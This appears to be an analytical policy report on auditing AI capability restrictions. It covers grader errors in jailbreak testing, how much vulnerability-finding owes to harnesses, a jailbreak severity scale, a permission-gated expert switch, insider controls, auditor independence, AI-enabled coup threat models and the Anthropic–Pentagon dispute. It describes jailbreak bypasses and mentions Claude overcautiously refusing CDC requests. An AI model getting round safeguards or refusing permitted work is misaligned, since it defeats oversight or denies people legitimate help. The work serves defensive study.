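GPT‑4o, acting as the grader, often counted Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance. All of the attack successes recorded against Claude were false alarms, compared with about a quarter of those recorded against GPT‑4o, so an auditor could not correct the grades by adjusting every model's results by the same proportion. A buyer who rejected any model with a recorded success rate above 30% would have rejected both, without learning that Claude had given the attackers nothing usable.

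The zero is less certain than it looks, because one person judged each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Riegler and colleagues also ran three automated graders with a published scoring guide, and all three rated GPT‑4o's answers as harmful much more often than Claude's. But the two that graded every answer still counted 4.9% and 11.6% of Claude's as harmful, partly because the guide gives credit for partial compliance. The human reader also skipped the answers that the first grader had marked as failures, so the true rates could be higher. Both models are now out of date, but it probably remains true that an AI grader can be wrong by different amounts for different models.

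### When the harness does the work

In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and had the same small model look for them. The full harness searched the code for suspicious patterns, ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared by hand, and used a tool that detects when a program mishandles memory. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

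The researchers then switched off the handmade parts and counted only what the model did alone. It triggered a crash from none of the nine flaws, pointed to the right line of code for two, and correctly named the type of flaw for only one. Even in the full harness, the one discovery credited to the model repeated what another component had already found.

The perfect score means little on its own, because the researchers had tuned five versions of the harness against the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100% by reading comments in the program that labeled the flaws. The difference between finding nine flaws and finding none is more useful, although it comes from one program and one very small model. The experiment can't show how much of a frontier model's success comes from its harness, but the AgentFlow results suggest that the harness still matters a great deal for larger models.

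An auditor who ignores the harness can therefore be wrong in either direction. A model that finds no flaws by itself may find many when it runs in a customer's harness. If it finds them only with a very good harness, removing the skill from the model might change little, because the harness could do nearly as well with another model. Auditors have to test the whole system, but that makes the results noisier. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that widening a test from a model to a system, or to several agents working together, adds many more sources of variation.

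### What an auditor should publish

Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish each capability result as a lower bound, together with the conditions of the test. They also want evaluators to report the model's contribution separately from the harness's, to count real harm by a published definition, and to let others inspect the evaluation code. These rules are meant to ensure honest reporting. They address separately who should have the legal duty to assess a system.

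For a restricted capability, a useful finding might read like this, with invented figures:

> We retrained the public version on 10 million tokens of security text, then gave it 40 exploit-writing tasks with 50 attempts at each, using the harness in the annex. It completed none. Under the same conditions, the unrestricted version completed 26 and the best open-weight model completed 9.

The result for the unrestricted version shows the test can detect the capability. If that version had also completed nothing, the auditor would have no reason to think the developer had removed anything. The result for the open-weight model shows how much of the capability an attacker could get elsewhere, and therefore how much the restriction still achieves. The finding also needs a date and an exact model version, because developers often change models and settings.

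Publishing a detailed account of successful elicitation could help attackers, since it is partly a set of instructions. Riegler and colleagues plan to publish their harness, attack strategies and scores, but to share the harmful answers only with researchers who ask. An auditor of a more capable model would probably have to withhold more. It might show the working techniques only to the developer and a regulator. The public could still see how many attempts the auditor made, how much it spent and what it counted as a success.

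### How serious is a jailbreak?

When an auditor gets past a safeguard, someone has to decide how serious the failure is. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for judging severity. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria. The scale runs from CJS‑0, for inconsequential findings, to CJS‑4, for critical ones, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

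| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already get the same result with public tools | It speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

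The four scores together determine the level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS‑0. Assessors may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example because the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

The capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in popular logging software, disclosed publicly in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring is sensible for a restriction that only delays misuse, but it also makes each score valid only for a particular date and set of tools.

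Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would presumably be rated CJS‑0, because every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit. But a jailbreak tested only on easy flaws gets a capability gain score of zero, and the scoring stops before anyone considers whether it would also work on hard ones. An assessor could use discretion to raise the level, but would need evidence from tests on harder flaws, such as the experiment Mowshowitz proposed.

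The scale also covers only cybersecurity and only ways around a block. If an auditor brought back a removed capability by retraining the model, a better measure would be how much text and computing the retraining took.

### A switch that leaves evidence

Outsiders can do limited testing of a switch without the company's help by opening ordinary accounts and asking for restricted work. This would reveal a switch that is open to everyone, but not one that the company had wrongly opened for a particular customer. To detect that, an auditor needs reliable evidence of which parts of the model ran for each request.

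In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) describe a design that produces such evidence. They start with a finished mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of this kind of model contain many small blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Huang and Singh freeze the model, add a separate group of private experts to two of its layers, and train only the new experts on the restricted skill.

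When a request arrives, a trusted service outside the model looks up the user's permission. The system applies the decision before the router makes its choice:

score used for choosing = router's score + mask

The mask is 0 for experts in the permitted group and minus infinity for those in the other group, and nothing in the user's prompt can change it. The router picks the experts with the highest scores, so it can never pick a forbidden one. In the two modified layers, users with permission get only the private experts, and everyone else gets only the original ones.

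The system denies permission unless the trusted record contains the logical value "true" in the right field. If the record is missing or malformed, or contains the word "true" as ordinary text, the user gets the public experts. The system also does not reuse stored calculations from a permitted request to answer one that lacks permission.

Huang and Singh tested the switch in 64 scenarios with a 30-billion-parameter model. In some, the user posed as someone with authority. In others, the permission record was damaged or the system processed permitted and refused requests together. The scenarios produced 152 permission decisions, and no private expert ran in any of the 96 refusals. Separate monitoring code attached to the private experts recorded 11,616 pieces of input, which matched the system's own log exactly. When the researchers refused permission and then granted it again, the model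 reproduced its earlier permitted answers exactly. A second, smaller model also ran no private experts when permission was refused.

A comparison with an adapter shows why an auditor should monitor what actually runs. Huang and Singh trained a LoRA adapter of almost the same size and put it behind a similar permission check. The adapter should have been idle when permission was refused, but the monitors recorded 1,225 calls to it, compared with about 2.9 million when permission was granted. Huang and Singh don't show that the stray calls gave users any of the restricted skill, and better software might have prevented the calls. But an auditor who checked only the permission setting would have concluded that the adapter was off.

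The experiment does not show that the public model lacks the restricted knowledge. The original model keeps everything it knew, so it may be able to do the restricted work without the private experts. The experiment tested a harmless skill, the use of software tools. On one test, the private experts raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0%. On another, the model scored 14.4% with them and 15.0% without them. The switch worked perfectly both times, so a developer could pass an audit of the switch even if the public model was already dangerous. GRAM addresses this problem by keeping most of the restricted knowledge out of the core. A regulator would probably want evidence both that the switch works and that the public model lacks the restricted knowledge.

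The guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the permission service, the weights, the routing software or the monitoring. Whoever controls the permission service can give a friend access, and the log will record the friend as an authorised user. Someone who controls the weights can run a copy of the private experts on another machine with no switch.

### Guarding against the people who hold the switch

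*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls against insiders of this kind. The March draft describes the security a developer would need against the most capable states, which might recruit or plant an employee. It is mainly about preventing weight theft, but several of its controls would also work for a capability switch.

One is two-person authorisation, in which two authorised people must approve a sensitive action. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that house protected systems. If the same rule applied to the switch, no employee acting alone could restore exploit-writing for an unapproved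 customer.

Requiring two officials to approve a restoration would slow down urgent approvals, because a hospital under attack at night would have to reach both of them. A company could reasonably require two people to restore a capability but only one to withdraw it, since a mistaken withdrawal is usually easier to undo.

The draft also calls for tamper-evident logs, though it leaves the design to the developer. A common method is to link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does:

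code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

If someone alters an old approval, its code and every later code no longer match. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, perhaps once a day. The outsider could then detect any later change to the entries up to that point.

An auditor with such a log can draw restored sessions at random and match each one to an approval. If 1% of sessions lacked a valid approval, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same calculation is less reliable in tests of whether a capability is absent, because an attacker looks for the method most likely to work rather than choosing one at random.

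An auditor who relies only on logs will miss any session that nobody recorded. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to support remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a statement of the software it is running. An auditor could compare that statement with the approved version. They acknowledge in their draft that today's commercial chips don't meet their requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections depend on the host computer's main processor. Even good attestation would cover only the chips the auditor knew about, so the auditor would also need a complete list of where the company keeps copies of the weights.

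Under separation of duties, different people would vet a customer, change the setting and review the log. The US government's standards institute already includes a control for this in its catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues build their draft on that catalogue and do not add a control of their own for it. For a trusted access programme, the most important separation might be between the people who vet customers and the people who sell to them.

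All these people would still work for the same company, and its leaders could tell them to open the switch. The draft lets a company's security chief certify its secure facilities, although Thiergart and colleagues question whether that gives meaningful assurance.

### Who audits now

CAISI, the official tester in the United States, can test models before release because developers agree to it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the government considered making the June order mandatory before settling on a voluntary version.

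Much of the federal review is secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the government was keeping its testing framework private. During a review, the submitted model is to stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it. Limiting their use might also reduce the risk from a company using a dangerous model internally before release. Companies working with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit theirs. In September a coalition asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

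CAISI's findings are sometimes public, as with its assessment of the Chinese model GLM‑5.2. The public knows of CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards mainly from Anthropic. Outsiders don't know how many attempts CAISI's researchers made or what they counted as a success. The centre has no commercial stake in Anthropic, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, so it is not independent of the officials who decide on such orders.

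Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more than CAISI does. As Riegler and colleagues note, it reported that GPT‑5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 71.4% and 68.6% on expert-level cyber tasks. It also gave the number of attempts at its simulated attack on a company. The institute is a useful check on CAISI because it answers to a different government, but the June shutdown showed that its access to American models is fragile.

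A few small private organizations also evaluate models. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and says that most such groups are nonprofits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded another nonprofit, AVERI, to promote independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes four levels of assurance that he and more than 30 other experts proposed. Level 1, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, roughly matched practice in January 2026. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

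### The auditors promised by 31 December

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees review compliance by then.

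Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits and both say they complied.

According to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if it meant only to make exploit-writing harder to access, an auditor could approve the controls without testing whether the skill was still in the model. The quoted clauses do not specifically require anyone to compare the list of users who have restored access with the list of approved users.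 The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the clauses do not mention publication.

An auditor also needs to be able to report an unfavourable finding without losing money or future work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that small evaluators can come to depend on contracts from the companies they assess. Their staff may own shares in those companies or hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias results towards what management wants.

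Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't like its rating could go to a more compliant competitor. The US government had certified those agencies, so Scholl doubts that licensing AI auditors would be enough. The comparison is strongest where a developer can choose and replace its auditor, as the accord allows. If a public authority assigned the auditor and collected the fee from the developer, the developer would find it much harder to shop for a favorable audit.

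Some officials have also distrusted the evaluators' motives. Eastland reports that outside evaluation had become nearly unacceptable to Trump because many safety reviewers had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Evaluators could answer part of this criticism by publishing their methods and funding, so that people who distrust their motives could at least check their results.

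Access will be as important as money. CNBC says the companies had not settled how much access their outside evaluators would have or whom they would report to. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed employees, said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An auditor may have to rely on those colleagues to find out about a copy of the weights or an approval that was never logged.

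## Does this control give its holders too much power?

An audit can show that a restricted capability went only to approved users, but not whether the people who approve them, and who keep the full model for themselves, have too much power over everyone else.

### Whoever can restore a capability also has it

When Anthropic blocks exploit-writing in Fable, it still has Mythos. A company hosting a GRAM model would likewise keep the virology module on its servers, whatever its customers' settings. Restricting a capability therefore takes it away from the public but not from the developer or any agency the developer supplies.

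In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued against licensing AI development because it would concentrate power. He argued that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, so a government that wants to prevent misuse has to limit the public to a narrow service. People inside the company that built the model would still have all of it and could use it to build the next one faster. Howard also argued that a board that licensed developers might become the most powerful group in the world.

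*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could end in a seizure of power. Coups have normally needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders with sufficiently advanced AI might not need them, because they could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leaders, or build systems with hidden loyalties. The paper also warns that a few senior people in a company or government might have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in cyber attack, weapons development, strategy or persuasion, and could use them to gain power until they were able to stage a coup.

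Access today is much less exclusive than that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another, hundreds of other organisations have restricted cyber capabilities, and open-weight models have followed within four to seven months. But a short delay can still be a large advantage. Roughly,

capability gap = speed of progress × time lag

so if open models stay six months behind while progress doubles in speed, the gap doubles too.

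A more immediate concern is a government that uses a restricted capability and also decides who else may have it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentions news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos around April. The agency's director also decides which models the June executive order covers. This does not show that the agency has misused either role, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it had.

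This control concentrates power because its holders keep a way to restore the capability. If a developer filtered virology out of its training data and never trained a fuller version, its executives would have no private access to that capability. But vaccine laboratories, the main reason for wanting restoration, would have no access either.

### Could a developer remove unwelcome ideas too?

A developer could in principle label political history for removal instead of virology. Howard warned in 2023 that if you control a secret model through which people get their information, you can "censor whatever you please". He gave no example, and nobody has publicly documented a developer using gradient routing or unlearning this way.

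Some developers do block political topics. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, to refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. A month later the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a copy it had retrained to discuss them. Perplexity could do this because DeepSeek had made the weights public, and probably also because they still contained much of the history the model was trained to avoid. If DeepSeek had filtered that history out of the training data, Perplexity would have had to add it through further training.

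Removal would also be harder to notice than a refusal. A model that had never learned about Tiananmen Square might produce a fluent but slightly vague account of China in 1989.

An auditor with access to both versions of a model could look for missing subjects without knowing in advance what the developer had removed. For each subject s in a broad collection of text, including politics, religion and history, the auditor would measure

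gap(s) = public version's loss on s − full version's loss on s

and list the subjects with the largest gaps. If the developer had removed only virology, the list should contain virology and perhaps some neighbouring biology. A large gap on the history of trade unions would need an explanation.

This test fails if the developer filtered the subject out of every version, because the versions being compared would lack the same knowledge. The auditor would have to compare the model with another company's, which might differ for innocent reasons, or inspect the developer's rules and word lists for filtering the training text.

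A government that wanted to censor would probably start with a less obvious subject than trade unions, such as how to tell whether the police have put spyware on a phone. A journalist or dissident may need to know this, but an official could have it classed as a dangerous cyber capability without mentioning politics. Computer security already includes hiding from surveillance, and OpenAI blocks even approved defenders from using its models to evade detection, though that rule is aimed at hackers.

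### Who has been left out

Unequal access has already caused complaints. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that in April Anthropic chose 12 US technology companies as the inner circle of Project Glasswing. When POLITICO asked officials from eight European national cyber agencies about Mythos, only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

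Banks and payment companies wanted Mythos to check their own systems. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications among the Indian companies asking for it in April. Several US banks already had access by then. In a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026), people familiar with the matter said European banks might get it within days or weeks.

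Payment Expert (2026) reports that the US government then intervened because it feared that advanced cyber capabilities would spread too widely overseas. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that it cleared some "trusted" American firms in late June. In mid-July, eleven weeks after the report that access would come within days or weeks, large British lenders still had no date for it. Harriet Rees, a banking executive who advises the British government on AI, said that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of US lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating with the US government on further access.

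A British bank and the London arm of an American bank face much the same attackers, so nationality seems to have mattered more than need. That could be favouritism, or it could be caution, since American officials can more easily vet and punish an American company.

Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, because the government has not explained how it decides. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the Commerce Department already had a centre to test models but no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Officials could restrict only models that add to what an adversary can already do, or any model with a sensitive capability. The second rule would let them restrict nearly every frontier model and give them wide discretion over whom to exempt.

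The administration's approach to alliances adds to the suspicion. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting their access to frontier models. An official from the United Arab Emirates said that trusted partners should help set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, a Business Standard column, argues that most past trade restrictions supposedly made for security reasons were really meant to help domestic industry, but it does not conclude the same about AI.

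Those excluded from access can still have other help. The European Commission had OpenAI's GPT‑5.5‑Cyber while it was still negotiating for Mythos. People outside Glasswing also benefit when its members fix widely used software, since an iPhone user in Mumbai gets the same update as one in Boston. But no member of the programme was going to check code that a payment company in Mumbai had written for itself.

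Excluded customers may also turn elsewhere. Rees said Britain should build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as China and France. If the restrictions are meant to protect America's lead over China, pushing British banks towards Chinese suppliers would be counterproductive.

There is less evidence about small defenders, who get less press coverage. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports a general complaint that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. The companies' own rules are better evidence, because they close the most permissive tiers to individuals. These rules also affect competition, because a large security vendor with OpenAI's approval can build a restricted model into a service that an unapproved two-person rival cannot match.

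### What would happen without the control

Ending the restrictions would not spread power evenly. Criminals, hostile states and anyone planning a coup would also get the full models. Running a model also takes computing power, so a company with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies than a hospital with ten, even if both have downloaded the same weights.

Howard answered that most people would use open models to create and protect, and that society would be safer if its best experts could all study threats with full access. This is plausible for software but much less convincing for biology, where thousands of well-meaning scientists with the same model may not be able to develop and distribute a vaccine in time.

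Hoefer also argues for control because nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread. A government that restricts a model too tightly can widen access later, but it can't recall published weights. This favours restricting a model first when officials are unsure how dangerous it is. The weakness of the argument is that concentrated power can also be hard to reverse, because the people who hold it decide when to give it up.

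Howard expected controls on models to fail because people would steal the models or train their own. Others did train their own, and the release of GLM‑5.3 supports his claim that such a capability is hard to contain. The release also weakens his prediction of a lasting divide between people who have the full model and people who don't, at least for that generation of models.

He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, to require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and to secure equipment such as machines that print DNA. Those measures would help whether or not models are open. But he argued that developing a model can't be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He overlooked that once a model is published, people can use it on private computers that no regulator can see.

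A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, treats concentrated control as a basic risk of AI and open-source models as a remedy. Training a new model is extremely expensive, but smaller companies can enter the market by cheaply adapting an open one. The essay warns, as Howard did, that licensing developers could leave only the largest firms in the field.

Open-weight models have limited this power in 2026, because they kept any company or government from withholding Mythos-level skills for long. But that depends on a few developers, many of them Chinese, choosing to publish their weights. According to Business Standard, China's commerce ministry met major technology companies in the summer to consider restricting exports of their best models. If Beijing did so, the weights already published would remain available but fall further behind newer models each year.

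Temporary central control seems less dangerous than wide access for capabilities, such as those in biology, that could cause a catastrophe nobody can repair in time. The case is weaker for cyber capabilities, because defenders can use them to fix software flaws and attackers will probably get them within months anyway.

### The Pentagon dispute

Competition between developers is one check on this power, and a developer's willingness to refuse its own government is another. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested the second, though it was about what the military could do with Claude rather than about knowledge Anthropic had removed from it.

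Claude Gov, a version for national security users, had looser terms than the commercial product and could be used even for offensive cyber operations. The contract still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

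On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, accusing it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

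The formal designation followed in early March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court. The California court described above ruled on 27 August, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on 25 September. Two law firm papers, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explain how the rulings differ.

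| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It had no access to deployed models | It trained the model and could influence later versions |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
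| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Urgency excused the lack of process |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

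The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. It abandoned that claim after evidence showed that the company can't reach a deployed model. Claude also can't degrade by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. In August, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

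The appeals court accepted a broader version of that argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what a company does, whatever its reasons.

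Their evidence of a national security risk included a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The refusals were an ordinary case of overcautious blocking, like those that defenders complain about.

The government has a serious argument against leaving this control with a supplier. Soldiers can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier for permission, and a Pentagon official said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed real-time calls for exceptions to one of the limits. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's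 Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters also can't remove the head of Anthropic, though they can remove a president.

Anthropic's power to change its next model is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which even Judge Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a weaker reason to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts what the Pentagon's contractors may use. Every developer has this power, so if it is a risk, all of them pose it. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its limits openly. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Under the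 majority's approach, a developer that kept its limits quiet might look safer than one that wrote them into a contract.

A developer with a GRAM-style switch would have even more of the power that worried the court, because it could decide exactly what knowledge to remove from each customer's version. An agency might then demand every module, switched on, with no conditions. A more modest protection would be for the agency to test its own fixed copy and keep it until it had accepted a replacement.

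Neither side had full control in this dispute. Anthropic decided what it would agree to and could train the next Claude as it liked. The Pentagon decided what to buy and made the refusal very costly. It also had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of the break. One company's refusal can't prevent a military use if a competitor will supply a model for it. Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic, so the courts have not decided whether a government can force a developer to provide a model on the government's terms.

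On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

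### Ways to limit the power

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable models with several independent parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule against misuse when the customer is the government, which objected to Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. Such a limit would be more secure in a statute, because a defence secretary could not negotiate it away.

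Using several suppliers prevents one company from using a government's dependence on it to extract concessions, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that refuses to help with something abusive. Sharing access creates more possible sources of leaks. Developers can reduce that risk by giving courts, legislators and outside researchers access to a hosted model instead of copies of the weights.

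**Split authority.** A law could require a second body to agree before a developer restores a dangerous capability for a customer. This goes further than two-person authorisation inside a company, where both people have the same employer. Suppose that each body wrongly approves 10% of bad applications and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

bad applications approved = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

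good applications refused = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

Requiring a second body's approval greatly reduces wrongful approvals but nearly doubles wrongful refusals. That may be worthwhile for virology but not for checking software patches. The benefit disappears if one body follows the other's lead, which is a risk when both answer to the same minister. To be much of a check on a military or intelligence agency, the second body would have to sit outside the executive branch.

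Developers could publish a list of every subject they have removed or blocked, including those they filtered out of the training data. The names would tell attackers very little, since it is already public that Anthropic restricts biology and cyber work. The list would expose removals made for political reasons only if someone checked it against the model, for example by measuring the gaps in loss described above. The list should also define each subject's boundaries, because "cybersecurity" could cover both writing exploits and finding spyware on a phone.

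A bank in Leeds and a bank in Ohio that provide the same evidence should get the same access. If a government thinks a foreign applicant is riskier, it could publish the extra conditions. Developers could also report what share of applicants they approve by country, size and type of organisation. They would then have to explain a low approval rate for small foreign firms, which may be due to weaker security rather than bias. Even under equal rules, access will remain unequal as long as large companies find the rules easier to meet.

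Someone who did not make the original decision should be able to hear an appeal and overturn the decision quickly. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the first final ruling came more than five months later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. If a defender had to wait that long for a restricted cyber capability, open-weight models might catch up first. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. Steptoe explains that the September majority asked only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguous parts of the law in the government's favour. A specialist tribunal could hear the classified evidence and rule within days, but Congress would have to give it the power to disagree with the Secretary.

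## Who should answer for a wrong decision?

A quick appeal can reverse a wrong decision about a restricted capability before it does much damage. Once the damage has happened, somebody has to explain the decision and perhaps pay for the damage, and it is often hard to say who.

Decisions to remove or restore a capability can go wrong in four main ways. A developer declares a capability removed, and then retraining or a better harness brings it back. Someone restores a capability to a criminal. A thief uses it through an approved customer's account. Or someone withholds the capability from a defender, who then suffers an attack it might have prevented.

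| What goes wrong | Who has control | Who has the knowledge | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "removed" capability is still there | The developer, which chose the method and the tests | The developer, and any auditor who retrained the model | The developer, which can release the model sooner |
| The wrong person gets it | Whoever approves applicants | The applicant; the vetting staff know only what they checked | The applicant, and the developer that charges for access |
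| A thief uses an approved account | The user, who guards the login, and the developer, which can cut it off | The developer sees the requests; the user knows which targets are authorised | The thief |
| A defender is refused and then attacked | The developer or official who refused | The defender, who knows its own systems | Whoever refused, by avoiding the risk of a bad approval |

The same party rarely has control, knowledge and benefit. When a thief takes over a tester's account, for example, the tester and the developer each have only half the information needed to recognise the attack.

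### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied what scholars call the problem of many hands to computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts her argument. No one person at a software company is responsible for every decision, and separate groups of engineers write parts that also depend on other companies' code. When the product hurts someone, the most visible cause may be far from the decision that led to the harm.

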